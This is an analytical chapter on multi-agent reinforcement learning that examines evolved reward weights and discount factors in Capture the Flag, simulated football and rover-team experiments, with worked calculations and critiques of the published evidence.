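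Close matches tell the learner more than one-sided ones, because their outcome is uncertain. But if every agent mostly meets its equals, strong and weak agents all win about half their matches, and their raw win rates say little about skill. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore compared agents by Elo ratings, a system from chess that also takes into account how strong the opponents were. The usual formula covers one player against one. For teams, they assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings:

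```
P(blue wins)  =  1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D  =  sum of blue's ratings − sum of red's ratings
```

The program searches for the ratings that make the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win. If blue has players rated 1,200 and 1,000 and red has two players rated 1,050, D is 100 and blue should win 64% of the time. If each blue player is rated 100 points above each red player, D is 200 and blue should win 76% of the time.

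The sum leaves out how well players fit together. A player who stays home to defend may be very useful beside a good attacker, but a team of two such defenders would seldom capture anything. This affects copying because the program decides who copies whom by predicting a match between a team made up only of the first agent and a team made up only of the second. Training matches always use four different agents, so the prediction rests entirely on how each agent did in mixed teams.

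A single rating also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists such cycles for Capture the Flag and every other game it compares, including Go and poker, so this is a general expectation about games and not a finding about these agents. Where there are cycles, an agent's rating depends on which other agents are in the population. Copying can then distort the ratings, since an agent gains points when the population fills with near-copies of a rival it beats.

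### Copying and mutation

From time to time the program pairs each agent with another and computes the probability just described. According to the 2018 paper, the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's probability of winning is "less than 70%". But the two probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one agent in every pair is below 70%. Taken literally, the threshold has no effect, and the lower-rated agent copies the higher-rated one however small the difference.

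The more natural rule would be that an agent copies a rival that beats it at least 70% of the time. With two identical players on each team, that corresponds to a lead of 74 rating points per player (D = 2 × 74). Under the literal rule, a rival's small and possibly accidental lead is enough to overwrite an agent. The more natural rule would prevent this and keep the population more varied.

An agent that copies another inherits its network, reward table and settings. Each inherited value then has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. One setting, the interval of the agent's slower memory, gets a new random value instead. After that, the agent plays 1,000 matches before it can change again.

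Each of the 13 reward weights has a 5% chance of changing during a copy, so the probability that none of them changes is 0.95¹³, or 51%. About half of all copies therefore spread a network and its reward without testing new reward weights.

### How strong the agents became

The full system in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) is called FTW, for "For The Win". Its rating passed that of average human players after about 100,000 matches of training and that of strong players after about 180,000. It finished close to 1,600, compared with about 500 for a random agent.

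Forty people with experience of first-person games played with and against FTW agents in randomly mixed teams. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two agents. A person had a chance of beating two agents only with an agent as a teammate, and even then the probability of winning was 5%.

The agents' advantage came partly from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempted tags succeeded, compared with 48% of people's. The researchers later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21% of matches against these agents.

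These tests also help assess selection by match results, because the agents had earned their ratings only against one another. A population can get better at beating its own members without becoming good at the game, but the matches with people show that the agents largely avoided this problem. Two professional games testers did find a weakness. They practised against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on, and after six hours they could win consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid them. On maps that changed with every match, the same testers won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%. No agent in the population had ever faced opponents who studied it in this way, so match results within the population couldn't select against predictable routes.

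### Learning from wins alone

The simplest comparison agent's only reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw at the end of each match. It played against copies of itself (self-play). After hundreds of thousands of matches its rating was still close to that of a random agent.

This failure is part of the case for dense inner rewards, but the test put the win signal at a greater disadvantage than it first appears. The training details give one discount factor, γ = 0.99, for all agents. At 15 steps a second, a reward 30 seconds away counts for about 1% of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.01%. At the start of a match, 4,500 steps before the end, the result is weighted by 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If the wins-only agent used this factor too, the result had almost no influence on what it did before the last half-minute. A discount factor much closer to 1 would have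 let the result influence earlier actions, though it wouldn't have solved the credit assignment problem.

The wins-only agent also trained without a population, so nothing adjusted its learning rate or other settings during training. The experiment shows that one well-established learning algorithm, with self-play and ordinary settings, couldn't learn this game from match results, but it leaves open whether a population could have.

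### What the evolved rewards contributed

Agents that learned from Quake's points in self-play did much better than the wins-only agent, but their rating levelled off below that of strong human players. FTW differed from them in several ways, so the gap in rating doesn't measure the value of the evolved rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues trained two intermediate versions to separate the changes. The first replaced self-play with the population but kept Quake's points. The second also replaced the points with evolved rewards. FTW added a different kind of memory to the second version.

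The clearest separate figures come from fetch, a simpler version of Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of an agent fetch as many flags as they can on indoor maps they haven't seen. None of the four agents below had trained on this task. The figures are averages from a test of 10,000 matches.

| Agent | Plays in training with | Reward | Memory | Flags per fetch match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
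| Self-play, Quake's points | copies of itself | fixed | one speed | 9 |
| PBT, Quake's points | a population | fixed | one speed | 14 |
| PBT, evolved rewards | a population | evolved | one speed | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | a population | evolved | two speeds | 37 |

The most important comparison is between the second and third rows, 14 flags against 23. Both agents used the same network and learning algorithm, and both trained in a population with PBT adjusting their settings. They differed only in the reward. Agents with evolved rewards captured about 64% more flags. Quake's built-in scripted opponents, which have full access to the map and game state, also captured 14.

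The other two changes raised the count by similar proportions, 56% for moving from self-play to a population and 61% for the new memory. Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020) explain how this kind of memory works in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One part of the network updates at every step and another only once every several steps, so information from the distant past passes through fewer updates to reach the present. This improves the learner without changing its reward. The full agent's strength therefore comes from the population and the memory as well as from the evolved rewards.

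Even the comparison of 14 with 23 leaves open what it was about the evolved rewards that helped. They differed from Quake's points in three respects:

- They gave weight to all 13 events, while Quake's points cover six.
- They included penalties, such as one for opposing captures, from the first match.
- Selection and mutation changed them during training.

Only the last of these is an effect of the outer process. The designers chose the first two, which might account for much of the gain, since a table with equal weights already tracks the match result more closely than Quake's points do. Testing this would require a population that kept its starting tables throughout while PBT adjusted everything else. If that population also reached 23 flags, evolving the rewards would have contributed nothing. None of the published comparison agents was trained this way.

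Fetch is also an odd place to measure the effect. With nobody to tag and no flag to defend, it tests navigation and teamwork but omits most of what separates Quake's points from the evolved tables. The evolved rewards may have produced better navigators, or the agents trained on Quake's points may have learned habits suited to a game with opponents. Agents trained on fetch itself, with +1 for each pick-up and each capture, reached 30 flags with the simpler memory and 44 with the full one. Some of that extra success must come from practice on the task, and some may come from a reward that fits it. The fetch figures also lack any measure of how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Over 10,000 matches, luck in the matches themselves matters little, but two training runs with the same settings can still give quite different results.

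Jaderberg and colleagues report that combining all the components performed best on the full game, which matches the order in the fetch table. The comparison between Quake's points and evolved rewards is clearer in the fetch results, though.

Quake's points were also a fairly good reward, since they all have the right sign and agents that learned from them became competent players. The comparison therefore shows that selected weights can improve on a reasonable reward designed for another purpose, but not what selection would do with a reward that led the agents away from winning.

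### What the weights turned into

The 2018 paper charts the relative sizes of three of the 13 reward weights during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled.

This is a plausible order in which to learn the game. An agent that can't yet find the flag gains little from distinguishing between kinds of defence, and picking up the flag is the first step towards capturing it. Once most agents can capture the flag, preventing the other team's captures decides more matches. The agents' behaviour changed in the same direction. They learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed teammates, but they mostly stopped doing so later, and towards the end they defended their own base more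 often. However, the weights, the networks and the opponents were all changing together, so we can't conclude from the chart that the larger penalty caused the better defence.

### How far could the weights move?

The published settings allow a rough upper limit on how much mutation could do. The calculation is not in the paper.

```
450,000 matches / 1,000 matches between changes  =  450 rounds at most

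450 rounds × 5% chance per weight                =  22.5 changes per weight
```

This assumes that the 5% applies to each weight separately, that an agent copies and mutates as soon as its 1,000 matches are over, and that no other agent copies it during those matches. If others can, a reward table could pass quickly from agent to agent, changing at each step, and might go through more than 450 rounds.

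The true number was probably well below 22. An agent mutates only when it copies a better one, so the best agents usually keep their weights until others overtake them.

The distance that 22 changes can cover depends on how many of them go the same way:

| Direction of the 22 changes | Final weight as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| All up | 55 |
| 14 up, 8 down | 2.2 |
| 11 up, 11 down | 0.64 |
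| All down | 0.007 |

(Equal numbers of increases and decreases shrink a weight, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96.)

The tagging reward and the penalty for opposing captures both doubled, which is well within this range. Any one weight could also have doubled without selection. If each change is equally likely to go up or down, the chance that at least 14 of 22 go up is about 14%. With fewer changes, a doubling by chance is less likely, and two together are less likely still. A weight that drifted upwards in a strong agent would also have spread along with that agent's network. The charted weights are therefore consistent with the idea that selection moved them in a useful direction, but they are weak evidence for it.

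The calculation also gives a clue about how the tables started. A weight needs about four increases to double, and with a 5% chance of changing each round, four changes take 80 rounds on average, or 80,000 matches. If all 13 weights had started at the same size, the large early reward for picking up the flag would have needed some time to emerge. That reward is easier to explain if agents drew a separate starting size for each event and the early winners happened to draw a high one for pick-ups. If so, much of the outer process was choosing among 30 random tables, and mutation adjusted the chosen ones afterwards.

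Some corrections were impossible however long training lasted, because multiplying a weight by 1.2 or 0.8 never changes its sign. If the designers had mistakenly entered a reward for losing the flag, selection could at best have shrunk it, to less than a hundredth of its size if all 22 changes went down, but could never have turned it into a penalty. A weight of zero also stays at zero, so if the population had started from Quake's points instead of the designers' own table, it could have adjusted the weights of the six events that Quake counts, but no agent would ever have developed a penalty for a capture by the opposing team.

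## Simulated football: shaping rewards and discount rates that change during training

The agents in Capture the Flag had thirteen reward weights but only one discount factor, so they looked equally far ahead for every kind of reward. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever et al., 2019), by a DeepMind group that included two of the same researchers, applied the method to simulated football and used selection to adjust a separate discount factor for each reward. It also cut the number of rewards to four, which makes it easier to follow what happened to each.

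### Four rewards with four horizons

Two teams of two play on a pitch of about 24 by 18 metres. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Players act 20 times a second, and a match ends with the first goal or after 45 seconds, so it lasts at most 900 actions. The inner reward has four parts, which Liu and colleagues call channels:

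| Channel | What the agent receives | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | a reward when its team scores | at most once a match |
| Conceding | a penalty when the other team scores | at most once a match |
| Running to the ball | the player's speed towards the ball, or zero if it is moving away | every step |
| Ball towards goal | the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal | every step |

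Each channel j has a weight α and a discount factor γ of its own, and the agent maximises the weighted sum:

```
J_inner  =  E[ Σ_j  α_j · Σ_t  γ_j^t · r_j(t) ]
```

At 20 actions a second, small differences in γ change the horizon a great deal. The values below are illustrations and not the ones that evolved:

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 1 second away | 5 seconds away | 20 seconds away | Discounted sum of 1 per step, forever |
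|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | almost nothing | 20 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 2% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 67% | 1,000 |

With a single discount factor, an agent that plans far enough ahead to value a goal 20 seconds away must also count the reward for all the running it will do in those 20 seconds. Separate factors let it value distant goals while using the dense rewards as short-term guidance. The discount factor also changes a dense reward's total value, as the last column shows. If γ for running to the ball falls from 0.99 to 0.95, a steady stream of that reward is worth a fifth as much, even at the same weight.

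### Why running to the ball is the more dangerous reward

The two dense rewards look alike, but only the one for moving towards the ball has the same fault as the reward that led the bicycle to ride in circles. A player earns reward for running five metres towards the ball and loses none for backing off five metres, so it can keep earning reward by repeating this until the match ends.

The reward for the ball's movement has no cut-off at zero in Liu and colleagues' description, so moving the ball back towards one's own goal costs as much as moving it forward earned. Without discounting, the sum over a match depends only on where the ball starts and where it ends:

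```
sum of (ball's speed towards goal × length of a step)
    =  distance to goal at the start  −  distance to goal at the end
```

The reward for moving the ball toward the goal is almost a difference of potentials, where the potential is minus the ball's distance from the goal. It isn't exactly one, because the potential isn't zero at the end of the match and the program moves the ball when it goes out of play. With a low discount factor, the reward for an advance and the penalty for the retreat that follows don't cancel, because the advance comes first and counts for more. Lengthening the horizon therefore makes this reward safer. A shorter horizon is better for the reward for running to the ball, because it reduces the value of backing off now to run in later.

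### Who copies whom

The population has 32 agents, and the program draws four of them at random for each match. It updates an Elo rating for each agent from wins, draws and losses, so goals and running affect selection only through results. After processing 2 billion steps, and then every 400 million, an agent faces comparison with another chosen at random. If its expected win rate against that agent is below 0.47, it takes over the other's network. (These steps include experience replayed from memory, so the agents played fewer steps than they processed.)

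A win rate of 0.47 corresponds to a rating deficit of only 21 points. But a win over an equally rated side adds just 0.05 points, so even a 21-point gap reflects hundreds of matches. An accidental copy is therefore less likely than the low threshold suggests.

The copying also differs from that in Capture the Flag, because the losing agent copies the winner's whole network but only about half of its settings. Each setting has a 50% chance of being copied and then, whether or not it was copied, a 10% chance of being changed by 20%. All four reward weights come from the winner in only one copy out of 16, so the copied network usually continues training under a mixture of the winner's and loser's rewards. This tries out more combinations but seldom preserves a set of reward weights that worked well together.

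### What evolved, and how play changed

Selection moved the settings in different directions:

- The relative weight on running to the ball fell quickly.
- The penalty for conceding first shrank towards zero, so that scoring mattered more, and grew again towards the end of training.
- The horizons for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards goal lengthened.
- The horizon for running to the ball shortened once the agents had learned to move.

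For the two dense rewards, the horizons would have to move in these directions to make the rewards less misleading. The conceding penalty fell early, plausibly because beginners concede often whatever they do.

Mutation can't have caused much of the early change. By 10 billion steps, an agent has had about 20 opportunities to copy, each with at most a 10% chance of mutating a given weight, so each weight has mutated at most twice on average. Two 20% changes can't bring a weight close to zero. If weights changed a lot by then, the main cause was agents copying one another's randomly drawn starting values.

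The players' behaviour changed over the same period. Early in training they ran at the ball as fast as they could, and teammates crowded around it. Later they ran at it less and spent more of the match at least five metres apart. The total number of passes hardly changed, but passes of more than 10 metres became far more common, eventually as common as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also altered one position in an agent's observations and measured how much its choice of action changed. At first the ball's position had by far the largest effect. From about 5 billion steps on, the other players' positions had a growing effect, starting with the teammate's.

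To test passing directly, they set up a situation in which one player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* gives the following counts for the first five seconds of play, over 100 trials per row, for one agent at two stages of training:

| Steps of training | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
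|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | right | 56 | 27 |

The columns count events, not trials, so the second row adds up to 121. At 5 billion steps the player tried to dribble regardless of where its teammate stood, so the 31 passes to the right may have been accidents. At 80 billion steps it often passed to both sides. None of the four rewards is given for passing, so the agent must have learned to pass because it helped with something that is rewarded, such as scoring or getting the ball upfield.

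The dense rewards never disappeared. Liu and colleagues plotted how much reward the trained agents expected from each channel, and the two dense channels dominated at the start of a match. The channels for scoring and conceding dominated only when one side had a clear advantage.

### Did evolution correct the shaping?

Liu and colleagues claim that shaping rewards tend to produce inferior policies and that evolution reduces this problem by adjusting the rewards' weights. Testing this requires training a population on the dense rewards with fixed weights. If the claim is right, that population should keep chasing the ball, or at least play worse than one whose weights evolve.

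No such population appears in the paper. The simplest agents trained without evolution and received rewards only for goals. All the agents with dense rewards also had evolution. The appendix adds a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, but all five evolved:

| Team | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for goals only, evolution | 898 |
| The same, with dense rewards | 956 |
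| The same, with memory in the network that predicts future reward | 1,006 |
| The same, with a separate prediction and discount factor for each channel | 1,069 |
| The same, with memory in the policy as well | 1,071 |

Adding dense rewards to an evolving population raised the rating by 58 points, equivalent to winning about 58% of matches against the team trained without them, so the dense rewards helped on balance. This doesn't show that evolution corrected them, because the result would be the same if they had been harmless from the start.

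The changes in behaviour don't settle the matter either. Running to the ball earns reward at every step and is easy to learn, while scoring is rare and hard. An agent with fixed reward weights might therefore also learn to chase the ball first and play football later, as it discovered how much reward goals bring. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times and took it as a sign that a setting matters if it evolved in the same way each time. They name two such settings, a learning rate and a bonus for varied actions, neither of which is a reward weight.

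The increase from 1,006 to 1,069, which corresponds to winning about 59% of matches, is the best available estimate of what the separate discount factors contributed. But the change that produced it also gave each channel its own prediction of future reward, which could help by itself. Against a fixed set of evaluation teams, agents with separate channels reached an average lead of 0.2 goals after 15 billion steps, while agents without them took 35 billion but finished higher.

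### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The evaluation teams ranked the agents differently from the tournament because results in this game are not transitive. Liu and colleagues played a million matches among ten teams that they had trained earlier in various ways. Three of these formed a cycle:

- A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1% against C.
- C won or drew 65.3% against A.

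These percentages count draws in favour of the first team, so they don't prove there is a cycle. If more than 19.4% of the matches between A and B were draws, B beat A more often than A beat B. The better evidence is that Liu and colleagues chose the three teams by Nash averaging.

Nash averaging is based on a game in which two people each secretly pick a team to play for them, knowing how every team does against every other. If one team beat all the rest, both people would pick it. If there is a cycle, any fixed choice loses to some other choice, so each person has to pick at random in certain proportions. Nash averaging calculates the proportions that no opponent can exploit and scores each team by its expected result against that mixture. A, B and C all received some weight. If a draw counts equally for both sides, three teams can share the weight only if each beats one of the others and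 loses to the other, or if all three are exactly even.

The Elo ratings did not show this. B ranked first of the ten with 1,084 and A ranked fifth with 1,016. From these ratings, the usual formula predicts that B would win about 60% of its matches against A (the paper gives 62%), but B won only 40.3%.

To see what a cycle does to selection, suppose for simplicity that none of the matches were draws and that the three teams make up a whole population. The best team then depends on which is most common:

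| Population | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 49% | 48% | **55%** |
| 20% A, 60% B, 20% C | **53%** | 52% | 40% |
| 20% A, 20% B, 60% C | 43% | **61%** | 49% |

Suppose style A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When A is common, C wins most and other agents copy it. Once C is common, B wins most and spreads, and then A does. Each copy includes the agent's reward weights, so a weight can rise and fall without the agents getting any better at football. In the football experiment, the penalty for conceding fell and then rose again. That may reflect progress from attack to defence, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or it may partly be a response to the styles common at the time.

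Nash averaging removes one source of this problem, because extra copies of a team share its weight and leave the scores unchanged. But the method can't account for styles that no team in the tournament plays. The team with the highest tournament rating did less well against A, B and C, and Liu and colleagues concluded that their training population was less varied than these three opponents.

### Humanoid players and two rewards too many

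The next experiment used Nash averaging for selection itself. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science Robotics* in 2022) gave the players human-like bodies with 56 controllable joint movements. Goals no longer ended the 45-second match, and the outer objective was to win it. Each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, so a result reflected how well that agent cooperated with itself. This avoided the problem in Capture the Flag, where ratings came from mixed teams.

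Because such a body is so hard to control, the agents first learned human-like movement from an hour and three-quarters of motion-capture recordings before playing football. Separate agents then practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. During the football stage, each agent received a penalty for moving in ways that resembled none of the drills. Selection tuned the strength of this penalty and the importance of each drill, along with the weights and discount factors of the same four kinds of reward as in 2019.

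Each population had only 16 agents, and training took six weeks. Play again went through two phases. For roughly the first day, teammates crowded around the ball. By the end, exactly one of them was near it for over 85% of the measured time, and about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres. When the experimenters gave a player the ball with a teammate waiting on one wing, it kicked towards that side 60% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

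Liu and colleagues (2021) compared four versions of the training, with three populations for each, by playing against 13 teams that took no part in it:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and the two dense rewards | best, and similar in all three populations |
| Drills, rewards for goals only | very poor; players scored but couldn't get up after a fall |
| Dense rewards, no drills | poor; players rolled along the ground or fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
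| Drills, the two dense rewards and two rewards for teamwork | good, but worse than the first version |

The last row is the most relevant to misleading rewards. A player received one of the added rewards for kicking the ball towards its teammate, and the team received the other for spreading out to control more of the pitch. With these rewards, the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower and the teams did worse overall, even though both rewards seem to encourage good football.

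Selection could in principle have fixed this, because it controlled the weights of the teamwork rewards, and reducing them almost to zero would have given nearly the same reward as in the best version. That did not happen in three populations and six weeks of training. Liu and colleagues (2021) write that evolution "appear[s] to struggle" with the larger number of settings, perhaps because the population is small. Two more rewards, each with a weight and a discount factor, raise the number from 13 to 17, not counting settings such as learning rates.

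The selection rule may also have been too weak. The program replaced the agent with the lowest score but copied one chosen at random from the population, so a mediocre agent's rewards were as likely to be copied as the best agent's. The teamwork rewards were also only mildly harmful, so agents with smaller weights on them would have won only slightly more often. These rewards are the clearest case in the football experiments of dense rewards that lowered the outer objective and stayed harmful despite selection. As in 2019, no version kept the reward weights fixed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether selection at least reduced the damage.

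### Eleven a side, with a flawed opponent in the pool

Selection by wins also depends on having opponents that test skill well. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, had difficulty with this in Google Research Football, a simulator of the full game. One shared network controlled ten players, and the game's built-in program controlled the goalkeeper. A match lasts 3,000 steps.

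Unlike Jaderberg and colleagues, they used "population-based training" to mean training against a growing collection of finished policies. In each round, a new policy learned to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, usually in the proportions that Nash averaging would give, and then joined the collection. The study shows how the choice of opponents affects what wins. It can't show whether selection finds good reward weights, because the researchers set the weights by hand and kept them fixed within a run.

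Song and colleagues first trained agents against the game's built-in opponent at its highest difficulty. The agents learned to win most of their matches by exploiting a flaw in the built-in program, which sometimes fails to recognise offside positions. When defending, all the agents' players moved into the opponents' half, where the built-in team often ran offside and lost the ball. The agents' players then charged at the goal. The inner reward, +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, was close to the true aim of the game, but the win rate was misleading because it measured success against an opponent with a particular weakness.

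When Song and colleagues put the built-in opponent into the initial population, the agents kept the charging style under every set of rewards tested, even though training against a population should discourage a trick that may fail against other opponents. In one run, the sixteenth policy had started to defend and lost to the built-in team, which attacks well. The seventeenth stopped defending, went back to charging and beat the built-in team again. This run also contained cycles, in which a policy could lose to the built-in team but beat another policy that beat that team.

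The agents got stuck on charging because the built-in opponent had a flaw that rewarded it and was skilled enough to beat any agent only halfway to learning another style. Since these intermediate steps lost matches, selection worked against them. In the game of tags and captures, by contrast, an increase that didn't reach the threshold had no effect on wins. The researchers had to remove the built-in opponent and fill the pool with the best policies from runs that used different rewards. Later they also added "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the current best policy.

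Two of their findings match the DeepMind experiments. First, with a discount factor of 0.995, one training run failed to learn to beat the built-in opponent when goals for and against counted equally. Training succeeded when the researchers reduced the penalty for conceding, and was fastest with a penalty of 0.2. In their analysis of failed runs, the network predicted bad results almost everywhere, because early experience consists largely of conceding goals. This supports the idea that the early fall in the conceding penalty in two-a-side football was useful and not just drift, though the evidence is a single failed run. Second, raising the discount factor to 1 made training more stable, which fits the longer horizons that selection produced for goals.

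Song and colleagues found that rewarding passes produced more of them, but most were unnecessary and many lost the ball. Penalizing loss of the ball discouraged passing altogether, and they found no practical way to balance the two. They had more success by changing the opponent. They report that agents facing a team that pressed hard for the ball learned to pass easily, even when their only rewards were for goals scored and conceded. This report describes their experience, not a controlled comparison.

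## Rover teams: keeping a misaligned reward apart from the outcome

Every agent in the humanoid football experiments learned from a weighted sum of all its rewards, so the two harmful teamwork rewards influenced its training as long as their weights stayed above zero. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that avoids this sum, called Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (MERL). One team of agents learns only from a dense individual reward, while a separate population of teams evolves only by the team's results. The program regularly copies the learning team into the population, where the copy survives if it gets good team results. MERL never changes the dense reward and only filters the policies it produces.

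### Two rovers and two targets

The main test problem is the rover domain, in which simulated rovers move around a flat area and try to observe targets. At the end of an episode, the team receives a reward equal to the share of targets it has observed. Each rover also receives an individual reward at every step, equal to minus its distance to the nearest target. The problem dates from 2004, and researchers still use it to test learning from a sparse team reward, as in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026).

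Khadka and colleagues begin with a small case in which the individual reward is misleading. There are two rovers and two targets. The first rover has enough fuel to reach either target. The second can reach only one of them, which happens to be the one nearer to the first rover. Call this one the shared target and the other the far target. The rovers can't communicate. The individual reward draws the first rover to the shared target, but the team observes both targets only if the first rover takes the far one:

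| First rover reaches | Second rover reaches | Targets observed |
|---|---|---|
| shared target | nothing | 1 of 2 |
| far target | nothing | 1 of 2 |
| nothing | shared target | 1 of 2 |
| shared target | shared target | 1 of 2 |
| far target | shared target | 2 of 2 |

A policy-gradient learner that received only the team reward learned nothing useful because the reward was too sparse. Evolution alone, which selects whole teams and randomly alters their networks without any gradient learning, produced teams that reached only one target. The table shows why. A random network is most likely to find the solution in which the first rover goes to the shared target, and after that no change to a single rover raises the score. The team gains nothing if the second rover also learns to reach the shared target, or if the first rover switches to the far target while the second still reaches neither.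 Either both changes must happen together, or one must spread by chance, much as the capture weight in the game of tags and captures had to drift to its threshold.

A third learner maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards. It learned to navigate, but its first rover also went to the shared target. Khadka and colleagues explain this by saying that the sum doesn't capture the team's objective. Whether that is so depends on the weight, as an invented layout shows. Put the first rover at position 0 on a line, the shared target at +2 and the far target at −4, and let the rover move one unit per step:

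```
individual reward on the way to the shared target:   −1 + 0 + 0 + …        =  −1
individual reward on the way to the far target:      −3 − 2 − 1 + 0 + …    =  −6
```

Going to the far target lowers the rover's individual reward by 5. If the second rover reaches the shared target, going to the far one also raises the team's result from one half to 1, so a team reward with weight W adds W/2. Without discounting, the far target is better when W is above 10. With a discount factor of 0.97 and an episode of 50 steps, W must be above about 43, because the team reward comes last.

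A large enough weight therefore makes the right behaviour optimal, but not easy to learn. Until the second rover reliably reaches the shared target, the first rover's choice of target doesn't affect the team reward, so the individual reward determines that choice at any weight. Raising the weight also brings back the credit assignment problem that the individual reward was meant to ease, because more of the total reward then arrives all at once at the end and depends on both rovers.

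### One learner among ten teams

Each team in MERL is a single neural network. The rovers share its lower layers, and each rover has its own output section. The population has 10 teams, and the algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Play. Every team in the population plays 10 episodes. Its fitness is the average team reward.
2. Store. The program records what each rover observed and did, together with its individual reward. The record for a given position in the team is common to the whole population.
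3. Select and vary. The four fittest teams, the elites, stay as they are. For the other places, the program holds small tournaments, in which the fittest of a few randomly drawn teams wins. It then combines some of the networks with those of elites and makes random changes to them.
4. Learn. The learning team, which stands outside the population, trains by policy gradients on samples from the stored experience. It maximises the individual rewards alone. It also plays episodes of its own, with random noise added to its actions.
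5. Migrate. A copy of the learning team replaces the weakest team in the population.

The population passes only experience to the learner, and the learner passes only network weights to the population. Unlike the agents in PBT, the teams in MERL's population never train on a dense reward, so a bad one can't spoil a good policy. However, a successful team can improve further only through random changes and combinations, which adjust a large network slowly.

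In the two-rover problem, a learning team that follows the individual reward sends both rovers to the shared target. This scores 1 of 2, no better than evolution alone. But the second rover now reaches the shared target, which is the half of the solution that selection alone couldn't favour. A descendant then needs only to change the first rover's target to double the team's score. Khadka and colleagues describe a similar division of work, in which the rovers learn to perceive and navigate from the dense reward, and evolution only has to find which rover should go where.

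MERL grew out of Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (ERL), a single-agent method that Khadka and Tumer designed for delayed rewards and described in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner and the population in ERL have the same reward, so there is no misaligned reward to guard against. In a test that involved balancing a double pendulum, the learner alone and ERL both succeeded in under 3,000 episodes when the reward came at every step, while evolution alone took about 22,000. When the whole reward came at the end of an episode, which could last up to 1,000 steps, the learner alone failed, evolution alone still took 22,000 episodes, and ERL took 10,000. In two other tasks, removing the selection step reduced ERL's performance by about 80%.

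### Three or seven rovers at one target

For the larger experiments, Khadka and colleagues made the rover problem harder by requiring several rovers to be at a target at the same time. They tested required numbers, called couplings, of 1, 3 and 7. The rovers aren't given this number. If too few arrive, the team gets no reward for that target.

The individual reward is incomplete here because it trains a rover to reach a target but not to arrive together with others. Suppose, for illustration, that each rover has a one-in-five chance of being at a particular target at a given moment, independently of the rest. A particular group of three is then there together once in 125 moments on average, and a group of seven once in 78,125. If training on the individual reward raises each rover's chance to one half, the group of three is there once in 8 moments and the group of seven once in 128. The dense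 reward thus makes the sparse outcome far more frequent, and the effect grows with the number of rovers that must arrive together.

Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with evolution alone and with two policy-gradient methods for teams, MADDPG and MATD3, averaging over five training runs for each. They counted the steps of all teams in a population, so MERL got no free experience. MERL did best at all three couplings, and the other methods deteriorated quickly above a coupling of 3. An appendix gives figures for a coupling of 3:

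| Method | Training steps | Team reward (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 2 million | 0.48 |
| Evolution alone, best of several population sizes | 100 million | 0.30 |
| Evolution strategies, best of several population sizes | 100 million | 0.10 |

Evolution strategies estimate a direction of improvement from many slightly altered copies of one network. Without the dense reward, they did worse despite using fifty times as many steps, so the dense reward clearly helped.

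MADDPG and MATD3 received either the team reward alone or a weighted sum of the two rewards. Khadka and colleagues brought both rewards to a common scale and tried a range of weights for the team reward. They settled on 10, but MATD3 made no progress on the task with any weight they tried. In one example with a coupling of 3, MERL's rovers formed two groups of three and observed three of the four targets. Rovers that MADDPG had trained on the mixed reward observed none. Some had learned to travel to targets but went without the others, and the rest moved apparently at random.

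These results are good evidence against a fixed sum of the two rewards. They don't show that separate rewards beat a sum whose weights change during training, as in the football populations, because the experiments included no such population. Khadka and colleagues object that the football method still depends on finding a good mixture, but they didn't test it on the rovers. The learners also differed in their discount factors. MERL's used 0.5, at which a reward seven steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, while the others used 0.97. A factor as low as 0.5 would make a team reward at the end of the episode almost worthless, so the difference is reasonable, but it makes the effect of the rewards harder to isolate.

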